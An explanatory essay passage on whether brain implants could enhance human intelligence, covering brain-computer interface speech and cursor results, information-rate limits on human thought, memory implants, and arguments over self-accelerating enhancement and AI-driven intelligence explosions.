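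Rainey has become more cautious about how likely such transitions are. In 2023 he called them "imminently realizable", but the opening of a later paper he wrote with Michael Hochberg, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes the question as speculative. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the 2026 paper does not predict a transition. Shi adds that a group can become a single unit of evolution without becoming a single mind. Natural selection could act on people and their phones together even if each pair thought no better than before.

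### Linking brains

Linked brains look like the closest match to the biological cases, because the parts would be living people. Experiments so far have connected people only very weakly. In 2015 Andrea Stocco and colleagues at the University of Washington had five pairs of people play a guessing game. One player had one of eight objects in mind, and the other, in a different building, used a computer to send her yes-or-no questions. She answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on her scalp detected which one she was looking at. If the answer was yes, a magnetic pulse to the back of her partner's head made him see a flash.

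The guessers named the right object in 72 per cent of real games, compared with 18 per cent of control games, in which the researchers had secretly blocked the effect of the pulse. If wrong guesses were spread evenly, a whole game conveyed about 1.4 of a possible three bits.

In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues at the same university linked people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two senders could see the whole screen. The receiver could see the falling shape but not the gap below it, and had to decide whether to turn the shape. Each sender signalled yes or no by looking at a flickering light, and the receiver either saw a flash or did not. The senders then had one chance to correct the receiver's decision. The five groups were right 81 per cent of the time on average. A single yes-or-no decision at that accuracy conveys about 0.3 bits. When the researchers made one sender's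 signals unreliable, receivers learned to rely more on the other sender.

The players sent answers, but none of them saw what a partner was picturing. A nod would have conveyed the same information faster. The senders still had to move their eyes to look at a light, so only the receiver's end of the link bypassed the ordinary senses. The experiments show that a computer can deliver a simple answer directly to a person's brain, but not that two people can think together.

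The table applies the four criteria to more developed versions of each level of integration.

| Level | Parts depend on the whole | Little conflict | Division of labour | New way of passing on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out or two-way implant | No. The user can live and have children without it. | Yes, but only because the device has no aims of its own. | Slight. Software translates signals. | A new channel, but nothing that children inherit. |
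| Cognitive implant | Possibly, if the user can no longer reason without it. | Depends on whose aims the software serves. | Yes. The implant remembers or reasons. | Yes, if people can copy memories. |
| Linked brains | Only if members can't function after they disconnect. | No. Members keep their own aims. | Possible. | Yes. Thoughts pass without words. |
| Mostly-machine mind | Yes. The remaining brain tissue can't function alone. | Depends on who controls the software. | Yes. | Yes, if the mind can be copied. |

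None of the levels clearly meets all four. A mostly-machine mind comes close, but its computers were never independent living things. Such a mind would be more like a body that had grown a new organ, unless it could be copied and produce descendants, as in Rainey's example of the companies.

The main obstacle for linked brains is conflict. West and colleagues explain that communication stays honest when faking a signal is impossible or would harm the sender, or when the sender and receiver want the same thing. Two business rivals might find it harder to lie over a link that picked up brain activity they couldn't control. That could remove some conflict, but somebody could still tamper with the software between them, and each rival might discover that the other really did want to ruin him. Cells in a body cooperate largely because they are copies of one another and share a future, and a cable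 wouldn't make either true of two people.

### Merged and copied selves

Vinge thought the era after the singularity would be strange even if people brought it about kindly, because pieces of a self could be copied and merged. He argued that ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them. Suppose a woman borrows money, copies half her memories into her brother's mind, and merges what is left of her own with a neighbour's. Three people, or parts of three people, may remember taking out the loan, and a court would have to decide which of them should repay it.

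Vinge speculated that there might be rules for distinguishing oneself from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. The two halves of a brain exchange enormous amounts of information and form one person, while two friends exchange much less and remain separate people. But a television sends millions of bits per second to a viewer's eyes without becoming part of her, and "The Extended Mind" argues that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, though it gives him only a few words at a time. A better rule would also depend on whether each side can change the other and whether either could carry on alone.

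Even one person's identity becomes uncertain if she lives long enough. Vinge wrote that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would repeat itself after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow. He wondered what fellow-feeling the later mind could have with the person it had been.

He treated copying and merging as features of strong superhumanity, but neither strictly requires it. Two people of average intelligence who merged their memories might be no better at physics than either was before, but existing law would still not fit their marriages, debts and votes. If enough people did the same, human affairs could stop following their earlier pattern even if no superintelligence existed.

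## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer

Musk's plan for keeping pace with AI and Kurzweil's larger neocortex both need a fast connection between brain and computer. Musk hopes for a million bits per second. Today's speech implants let people who can no longer talk clearly produce words at up to about half the pace of ordinary speech, or between 5 and 20 bits per second, depending on how one counts. The speed of sending information into the brain is harder to measure, and so far users have perceived only simple things.

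### Reading words out of the brain

The longest record comes from Casey Harrell, the man with ALS whose implant turns attempted speech into text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours in just under two years and kept a full-time job. For the first nine months a research assistant had to set it up. After that his carers could do it in about 20 minutes, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days.

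Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates which of 39 English speech sounds Harrell is trying to make. Other software then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, more than twice that of an average college-educated adult, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. Harrell produced 183,060 sentences this way, at an average of 56 words a minute. He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a mouse controlled by head movements, and 6.8 with interpreters who were used to his speech.

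When Card and colleagues asked Harrell to repeat sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right. He was voicing the words as best he could, at about 31 words a minute. In daily life he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring, but accuracy on the same test fell to 96.5 per cent when he did this.

Only Harrell knew what he had meant to say in his own conversations, so he rated each sentence himself. He called 53.3 per cent completely correct, corrected another 12.9 per cent, and rated 26.1 per cent mostly correct. His sentences averaged about eleven words. If each word had a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, nine sentences in ten would have been perfect. Since only about half were, the decoder probably got at most 94 per cent of his words right in ordinary use. That is still accurate enough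 for conversation, and it describes daily life with the implant better than the 99 per cent figure does.

The study has only one participant. Wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers too bulky to leave the house. But more than 90 per cent of the electrodes in each array were still detecting neurons firing after 19 months, which is encouraging because scarring can degrade the signal.

Neuralink has announced a faster result but given much less detail. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A speech implant tested in 2023 reached 62 words a minute, but with 23.8 per cent wrong. Neuralink hasn't published a paper or described the task, so the participant may have been copying sentences, as Harrell did in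 his most accurate tests. According to its registry entry, Neuralink's *VOICE* trial plans to enrol six participants, mainly to test whether the device and the surgery are safe.

In September 2026, the Texan company Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, had used a fully implanted device to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. She can still speak a little, but few people besides her husband understand her. The company quotes two of her answers that the device decoded perfectly, but gives no speed or error rate. The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech, which matters for reading thoughts that a person makes no effort to say.

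### Moving a cursor

Harrell also moves a cursor by imagining hand movements. In one test he selected tiles in a 14-by-14 grid at 2.9 bits per second. Choosing one of 196 tiles conveys about 7.6 bits, so this is roughly one correct choice every two and a half seconds. An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, reached only 0.8 bits per second on the same grid. But on a 6-by-6 grid, with much larger tiles, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the implant.

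Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant named Nick exceeded 10 bits per second within a week. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a mouse scored between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second, while Brainfingers, a headband, scored less than 0.5. Nick's score isn't directly comparable with these, because the mouse study based its scores on the size and distance of the targets, while grid tests like Nick's use the number of tiles. Still, a good implant may now be about as fast as a mouse.

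### Converting words into bits

A word conveys more bits the harder it is to predict. Neuralink's participant produced 75 words a minute, or 1.25 a second. If all 125,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would convey log₂ 125,000, or 16.9 bits, and the rate would be about 21 bits per second.

Errors reduce this. If *N* is the number of words in the vocabulary and *P* is the chance that a word is right, then

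bits per word = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

The formula assumes that a wrong word is equally likely to be any of the others. With *P* at 0.942, it gives 15.6 bits per word, or about 19.5 bits per second.

But real English is predictable. Someone who reads "I'd like a cup of" can guess the next word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and later researchers measured English at only about one bit per character. At five characters per word, 75 words per minute is 6.25 bits per second, or a little under 6 after accounting for errors.

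The lower figure is the better estimate. The decoder relies on the predictability of English to choose between words that sound alike, and it would presumably make far more mistakes if the participant tried to say random words from a dictionary. Nobody has shown that an implant can convey 19.5 bits per second with random words.

The table uses one bit for every character and ignores errors. The last two speeds come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how quickly people take in and act on information.

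| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell with a head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Harrell with his implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 | 13 |

Estimates of the information rate of speech are sometimes much higher. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites one of about 39 bits per second, based on the sounds of speech, and another of about 13, based on its words. A listener who knows the language can predict many of the sounds from the words, so the lower estimate is the right comparison for text from an implant.

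### Why people may be limited to ten bits per second

A perfect speech implant would therefore roughly double Neuralink's rate. To go much further, people would have to produce thoughts faster than they can speak them. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that people do, and estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

The typist in the table is one of their examples, but her fingers might be limiting her speed. They address this with a contest in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and took slightly longer to solve it. If his hands were the bottleneck, he should have needed much less time to study the cube than to solve it.

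Having to memorise what he saw may not explain why he was slow, since memory champions, who have to remember for longer, do about as well. One learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Ten bits per second is a round number. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 for simple laboratory choices to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

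These rates are tiny compared with those of the senses. By their estimate, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex conveys about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. They don't claim to know why people are so slow, but they attribute much of the gap to the senses processing many things at once while thought handles one at a time. For example, we can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

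Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that our thoughts are far richer than anything we can express in real time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant. They compare the belief to the feeling that we see a whole scene in sharp detail. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table find out how little they took in. The architect who seems to picture an entire staircase may also be picturing only a few of its features, in which case an implant would have less to read than she thinks.

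### Objections to the estimate

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits per second contested. Some of the dispute is about which signals to count. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which matter most for someone who wants to think with a computer.

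In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, chief executive of Paradromics, accepts that people make decisions at less than 50 bits per second but thinks this is a poor guide to what an implant should do. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the player also finds the animal in the picture, aims, and feels the ball leave his hand, which is what makes the game fun. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but he would miss most of that experience.

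Angle also calculates that describing a person's posture roughly, with 14 groups of joints in one of ten positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. His company sells implants and has a commercial interest in promoting high data rates, but his argument is a sound reason to build fast implants for movement and sensation. It doesn't suggest that such implants would make anyone think faster.

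He is also right that a slow output can require a fast recording. A speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate, even though the number takes only a few bytes. Harrell's system takes 30,000 voltage measurements a second from each of 256 electrodes, nearly 7.7 million in total, to produce English at fewer than five bits per second. Adding electrodes could make the words more accurate without increasing how much Harrell has to say.

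A more serious objection, for anyone interested in enhancement, is that all the evidence comes from people using ordinary bodies. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) makes this point, but also suggests that a better connection may not make the brain form its next decision any faster. Someone who had used a two-way implant since childhood might learn to do things no typist or card memoriser can. Zheng and Meister's survey makes this look unlikely but can't rule it out.

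Bits per second do not measure intelligence. A mathematician who spends a week on a conjecture and then announces that it is false has conveyed one bit. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 options, so a person who sent a powerful computer one well-chosen ten-bit instruction every second could direct a great deal of work. She would hardly need a faster connection if the options were good, but she would have to think faster if she needed to understand what the computer did with each instruction.

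### Writing sight and touch into the brain

Information going into the brain need not be so limited, because the senses already deliver huge amounts of it. The brain can also do a lot with a crude signal. A cochlear implant uses at most about two dozen electrodes to stimulate the auditory nerve, which has some 31,000 fibres, yet many users can follow speech.

Artificial sight has been harder. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of PRIMA, a chip two millimetres wide that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost central vision to macular degeneration. Glasses with a camera project an infrared image onto the chip, and its 378 pixels stimulate the remaining cells. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart, and many used the device at home to read numbers and words. If every pixel switched on or off thirty times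 a second, the chip would deliver at most about 11,000 bits per second.

PRIMA helps only people whose optic nerve still works. For others, researchers have stimulated the visual cortex directly, which makes the person see spots of light called phosphenes. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine found that switching on several electrodes at once gave people a jumble of spots, but sweeping the current from one electrode to the next let them see a shape, like a letter traced on the palm. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. That would be under 7 bits per second even if all 26 letters had been used and were equally likely, and the experimenters used a much smaller set. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could identify some letters and the edges of objects with 96 electrodes in her visual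 cortex.

Zheng and Meister suggest giving blind people a computer that describes the scene aloud instead. Angle agrees that this is probably more useful than a hundred flashes of light, but points out that somebody who wants to see her children's faces again won't be satisfied with a description.

A little touch information at the right moment can help a great deal. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh tested a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When they also stimulated the touch area of his brain as the robot's fingers made contact, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He no longer had to judge by eye whether he had a grip. In later experiments, two people felt edges and movement across the skin when researchers stimulated several electrodes in patterns. A natural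 hand still provides far more information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites an estimate of a million bits per second for the sense of touch as a whole.

### Implants meant to improve memory

Experiments on memory are more relevant than those on sight and touch to the question of whether an implant could make anyone more intelligent. Nearly all the memory experiments have involved people with severe epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so doctors could find where their seizures began, and who agreed to take memory tests while in hospital.

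Early results conflicted. In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues found that stimulating the entorhinal area, which feeds information to the hippocampus, helped a few patients learn their way around a virtual town. But when Joshua Jacobs and colleagues tested 49 patients in 2016, stimulating that area or the hippocampus made memory worse.

One possible explanation is that constant stimulation disturbs a brain that is already doing well. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues therefore trained a decoder for each of 25 patients to predict, from brain activity while the patient studied a word, whether the patient was likely to forget it. The computer delivered a pulse only when the decoder predicted forgetting. In 2018 they reported that stimulating the side of the temporal lobe in this way increased recall by 15 per cent, so that somebody who would have remembered 20 words from a long list would remember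 23. In 2023 Michael Kahana and colleagues used the same approach with eight people who had suffered traumatic brain injuries, and recall rose by 19 per cent.

Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) adapted the method for people after it had helped rats remember which lever to press. They used signals modelled on those each patient's hippocampus produced when it successfully formed a memory. Eight patients had to pick out a picture they had seen shortly before, and their performance improved by 37 per cent over baseline. In a test with a longer delay, it improved by 35 per cent.

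These are the largest effects, but they come from very few people, and a follow-up had weaker results. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues, from the same group, tried to strengthen 14 patients' memory for particular categories of image, such as animals or buildings, by stimulating the brain with a fixed pattern for each category. Performance changed noticeably in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were declines. Patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain did better.

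These devices made patients more likely to remember something they had just seen, but none of them put a new memory into anyone's head. The gains are smaller than healthy people can get by practising. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues taught beginners to remember words by imagining them along a familiar route. After six weeks of training, the beginners could recall about 35 more words from a list of 72 than before.

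Nobody has shown that an implant raises a healthy person's abilities above their natural level, and the trials so far could hardly have done so because all their participants were patients. The closest evidence comes from animals, such as the healthy rats that improved at the lever task. Nick may move a cursor faster with his implant than some people do with a mouse, but he got the implant because he is paralysed, and it doesn't help him decide where to point.

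### Which limits engineers could remove

Harrell can talk with his friends and do his job again with an implant that carries about 5 bits per second, far less than the 100 that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients in 1993. Vinge probably underestimated the capacity of the eye when he gave a figure of a million bits per second for a link to the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister calculate up to 100 million by multiplying a million nerve fibres by 50 pulses a second and two bits a pulse. Others, including Bostrom, put it closer to 10 million. By any of these estimates, PRIMA carries about one per cent or less of what the optic nerve could.

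That gap is mostly an engineering problem, as are Harrell's wires, his cart of computers and the one or two seconds he waits for the final version of a sentence. More electrodes, placed more precisely and lasting longer, would help with sight, touch and movement, and nothing obvious in the brain would prevent artificial vision from becoming much sharper.

For words, however, the brain soon becomes the limit on speed. A speech implant that worked perfectly would carry about 13 bits per second, and Musk's million bits per second would be more than 70,000 times that. Bostrom argued that reading has a similar limit. People read at between 28 and 45 bits per second and understand less if they go faster.

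A cognitive implant might escape some of these limits. It would have to exchange signals with the brain as one brain area does with another, and those exchanges are much faster than speech. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. If each carried the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for a neuron in the cortex, the total would be two billion bits per second, though much of it would be redundant. At the same rate, an implant with a thousand electrodes, each connected to its own neuron, would carry 10,000 bits per second. Engineers could in principle close that gap, but they would also need to know what the signals mean, and the memory experiments have so far only strengthened a few patterns that the patient's own brain had produced.

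Even then, if people can consciously follow only one line of thought at a time, a scientist would have to consider her implant's suggestions one by one. A good implant could make her much more productive by putting the best suggestion first, but that would require very little bandwidth, and most of the extra intelligence would be in the computer.

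## Whether enhanced people would speed up their own enhancement

Suppose an engineer who designs implants gets one that makes her better at her job. She might use it to design a better implant, then use that implant to design the next. Vinge and Chalmers both think a self-improvement loop could start this way. How far the loop went would depend on how much each new implant improved the designers, how long each one took to arrive, and how much of the design work the designers' own neurons still had to do.

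### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence. Suppose ordinary engineers can make an implant that leaves its users 10 per cent more intelligent. If the thesis is true, engineers who use the implant can design minds 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that ordinary engineers could design, so the next implant makes its users another 10 per cent more intelligent. Chalmers suggests that the thesis might need to hold for only a hundred or so rounds.

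Chalmers supports it with one brief example. He treats the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person as fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and an average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad objects that a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries had yet to be made, is poor evidence about the hundredth round. He also points out that Chalmers has switched from intelligence to skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they didn't design computers.

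Chalmers accepts that when one ability keeps improving itself, other abilities improve with it only if they are correlated with it. This condition matters more for implants than for AI. An AI that gets better at programming is getting better at the kind of work that produced it. But someone whose implant doubles their memory for what they have read may be hardly any better at finding a coating that keeps scar tissue off an electrode, because that takes experiments on living animals.

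A better argument for a large first gain is that a small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. On the usual scale, about 1.35 people in a thousand score above 145. If an implant raised everyone's score by ten points, nearly ten in a thousand would, about seven times as many. If most breakthroughs come from such people, this could speed up research a great deal. But a second ten-point rise would multiply their number by only about five, and a third by just over three.

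### Gain, time and the brain's share

In one round of self-enhancement, enhanced engineers design and test a new implant, surgeons fit it, and the engineers learn to use it well enough to design the next one.

If every generation brings a gain of 10 per cent, ten generations make people 2.6 times as intelligent, to the extent that such multiples mean anything. But Chalmers also considers that a gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. People would then become only about 1.21 times as intelligent, however long the series continued, and nearly all of the increase would come in the first four generations.

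The time each generation takes also matters. In Solomonoff's model, the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. If surgery and trials always take at least a year, the first generation still takes two years but each later one takes one year, so ten generations take 11 years. After the first generation, intelligence grows by a steady 10 per cent a year, and a thousandfold rise takes 74 years.

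Ord thinks an AI explosion might go through similar phases. Growth would speed up while generation times were falling, settle into a fast but steady exponential once they reached their minimum, and level off as the technology approached its limits. If that minimum were one year, enhanced people would reach the steady phase almost at once.

The third quantity is the share of the work that stays at biological speed. If that share is *b*, and a computer does the rest *s* times as fast as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

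1 / [*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*]

| Share left to the brain | Computer 10 times as fast | Computer 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a tenth of the work stays at biological speed, even an infinitely fast computer can only make the whole job ten times as fast. With a computer a thousand times as fast, the engineer's brain accounts for 99 per cent of the remaining time, so an even faster computer would hardly help her. She could speed up further by giving the computer more of the work, but then less of the improvement would depend on enhanced people.

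### How long a new implant takes

A one-year minimum is optimistic for new hardware. Neuralink started in 2016 and put its first implant in a patient in January 2024. Paradromics started in 2015 and got its first long-term user in 2026. NeuroPace, which makes the RNS System for epilepsy, started in 1997, began testing the device in people in 2004 and won US approval in late 2013. If each generation took ten years and raised intelligence by 10 per cent, ten generations would take a century and intelligence would grow by about 1 per cent a year, more slowly than most economies.

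Revisions can come much sooner than new devices. Most of the electrode threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place within weeks of his operation. Neuralink's surgeons placed the threads deeper in the second patient, about seven months after Arbaugh's operation. The company also rewrote the software that interpreted the signals from Arbaugh's remaining threads, and he was soon controlling a computer cursor better than before.

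Software can improve even faster than that. Twenty-five days after Casey Harrell's operation, researchers recorded his brain activity for half an hour and trained a decoder that got 99.6 per cent of his words right from a vocabulary of 50. On the second day of use, after about another hour and a half of recording, the decoder got about 90 per cent right from a vocabulary of 125,000. Harrell's electrodes have the same basic design as those Matthew Nagle, a paralysed man, received in 2004. Nagle could move a cursor and open email, while Harrell can hold a conversation. Harrell has more electrodes, in an area that controls speech, but much of the difference comes from nearly twenty years of improvements to decoders.

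So an enhanced engineer might update her implant's software every week and replace the implant every ten years. The weekly updates could sustain an explosion only if they kept helping for long enough. Ord doubts that such fast loops would achieve much by themselves. One of his examples is an AI agent that redesigns the software around its underlying model in seconds. It would probably run out of useful changes soon, because the model itself would never change. A cognitive implant's software would have more room to improve than Harrell's decoder, which can at best convey exactly what he means. But the implant's software would still have to work with the same electrodes and brain.

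People determined to enhance themselves might skip the trials. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, a neurologist who had pioneered speech implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain. Kennedy temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later had to remove the electronics because the wound wouldn't close. He recorded some useful data, but the implant didn't improve his ability as a neurologist. Without trials, each round of enhancement would still take at least as long as a person needs to recover from surgery and learn to use the device, perhaps a few months. The designers would also know less about which changes had worked, since some harm, such as scarring, takes years to appear.

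Faster thinking would shorten only part of each generation. If a generation takes four years of design and six of surgery and trials, engineers who design ten times as fast would shorten it from ten years to 6.4.

### The case against sustained acceleration, and the reply

Thorstad's arguments are about AI, but most of them apply to any technology that people hope will improve itself. He begins by placing the burden of proof on those who claim that intelligence will keep growing faster and faster until it is far beyond the human level. This claim is extraordinary, so supporting it takes much better evidence than showing that nothing rules it out.

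Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but their research became 18 times less productive, and they made up the difference by spending far more money and employing far more people. Thorstad thinks the problems themselves cause the decline, so more intelligent researchers wouldn't remove the cause.

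He adds that a single slow step can hold up a process, and that energy, money and the size of atoms eventually limit growth. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains on tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

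Tom Davidson, who studies AI at the research organisation Forethought, replied with a co-author in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, which requires the sustained acceleration that Thorstad disputes, from a weak one, which requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate.

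With 21 others, Davidson also co-wrote a more recent assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It uses a quantity called *r*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates.

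The estimates they use for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, each doubling of software quality would take about three quarters as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

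Software research also needs computers to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion from software alone depends largely on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by thinking harder. If they mostly can't, adding AI researchers soon stops helping, and such an explosion would require each idea to make the next so much easier to find that human researchers would have produced an explosion anyway. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

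Thorstad is right that claims of sustained acceleration need strong evidence, and estimates of *r* with such wide ranges don't provide it. But his examples come from industries such as pharmaceuticals, whose products don't do the research, whereas AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. For software, then, the weak version is well supported and the strong version is possible.

### What carries over from software to brains

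Ideas are getting harder to find, which would affect implant designers as it affects everyone else. The reply works less well for them, because it depends on better software adding to the research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as it does now. Copying an AI researcher takes seconds, while an enhanced engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train and then needs an operation. Enhanced people may have an advantage in their variety, since copies of one AI may all make the same mistakes.

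If *r* is about 1.4, the middle of the estimates for software, progress accelerates when each doubling of quality raises research effort by more than about 64 per cent, because 2^(1/1.4) is about 1.64. Nobody has estimated *r* for implants, but suppose it is the same. Suppose also that an engineer's implant already does its part of her work ten times as fast as she could, and that the next version is twice as fast as that. If her brain still does half the work, the upgrade speeds up her work as a whole by only 5 per cent. If her brain does a tenth, the gain is 31 per cent, still below the 64 per cent needed.

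If only a hundredth of the work stays in her brain, doubling the implant's speed makes her 83 per cent faster, enough for progress to accelerate. The acceleration doesn't last, because once the implant is a hundred times as fast as she is, doubling its speed again makes her only 33 per cent faster. On these assumptions, enhanced people could keep their progress accelerating only by repeatedly reducing the share of the work that their brains do.

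Physical limits would also affect brains sooner than computers. Chips and algorithms may still improve a great deal, but neurons are already about as fast as they will ever be. Chalmers writes that even if gains in intelligence diminish, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This fallback argument doesn't apply to people who think with neurons, because they can't get the large increase in speed.

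The weak version applies best to enhanced people. If implants made a hundred thousand scientists 20 per cent more productive, the effect would be about the same as adding twenty thousand scientists. That would be very good, but the gain would come only once with each new implant, and each might take ten years to develop.

### What people add once machines lead

The loop also requires the human part of an enhanced mind to contribute something. Nobody has a cognitive implant, so no experiment has compared a person who has one with the same computer working alone. The closest evidence comes from people who work with computers through a screen.

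Chess players have been teaming up with computers for longest. In 1998 Garry Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in a match of fast games. A month later they played again, each using a computer, and drew 3–3 because the computers cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at deciding which computer to consult and when to believe it. That skill now gives players very little advantage. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days over a move, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

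In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combinations generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended most on which of the two that was. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. People who were better than the AI at a task seemed to know when to overrule it, while people who were worse often overruled it when it was right. The combinations did better on creative tasks, such as writing, but few of the experiments tested these.

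Later studies in medicine found much the same. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, scored 76 per cent, and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the same level as GPT-4 alone.

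Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested 1,298 members of the public on descriptions of medical problems. The AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when they received the full description, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who didn't use the models. Many left out important symptoms, and many failed to pick out the right answer when the AI gave it to them.

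The AI models in these studies are now old, and a brain implant might avoid some of the failures. For example, a person who couldn't describe a pain in words might convey it directly. But an implant would not by itself help someone recognise the right answer. A closer connection might even make that harder, if the computer's suggestions felt like her own thoughts and she couldn't tell which to doubt. And as AI improves, people outperform it at fewer tasks.

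### Research that AI does without people

AI research is the best example of how quickly the human share of work can shrink. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up is probably higher, because AI also helps with the rest, but the calculation shows why a laboratory can automate a good deal of its work without causing an intelligence explosion.

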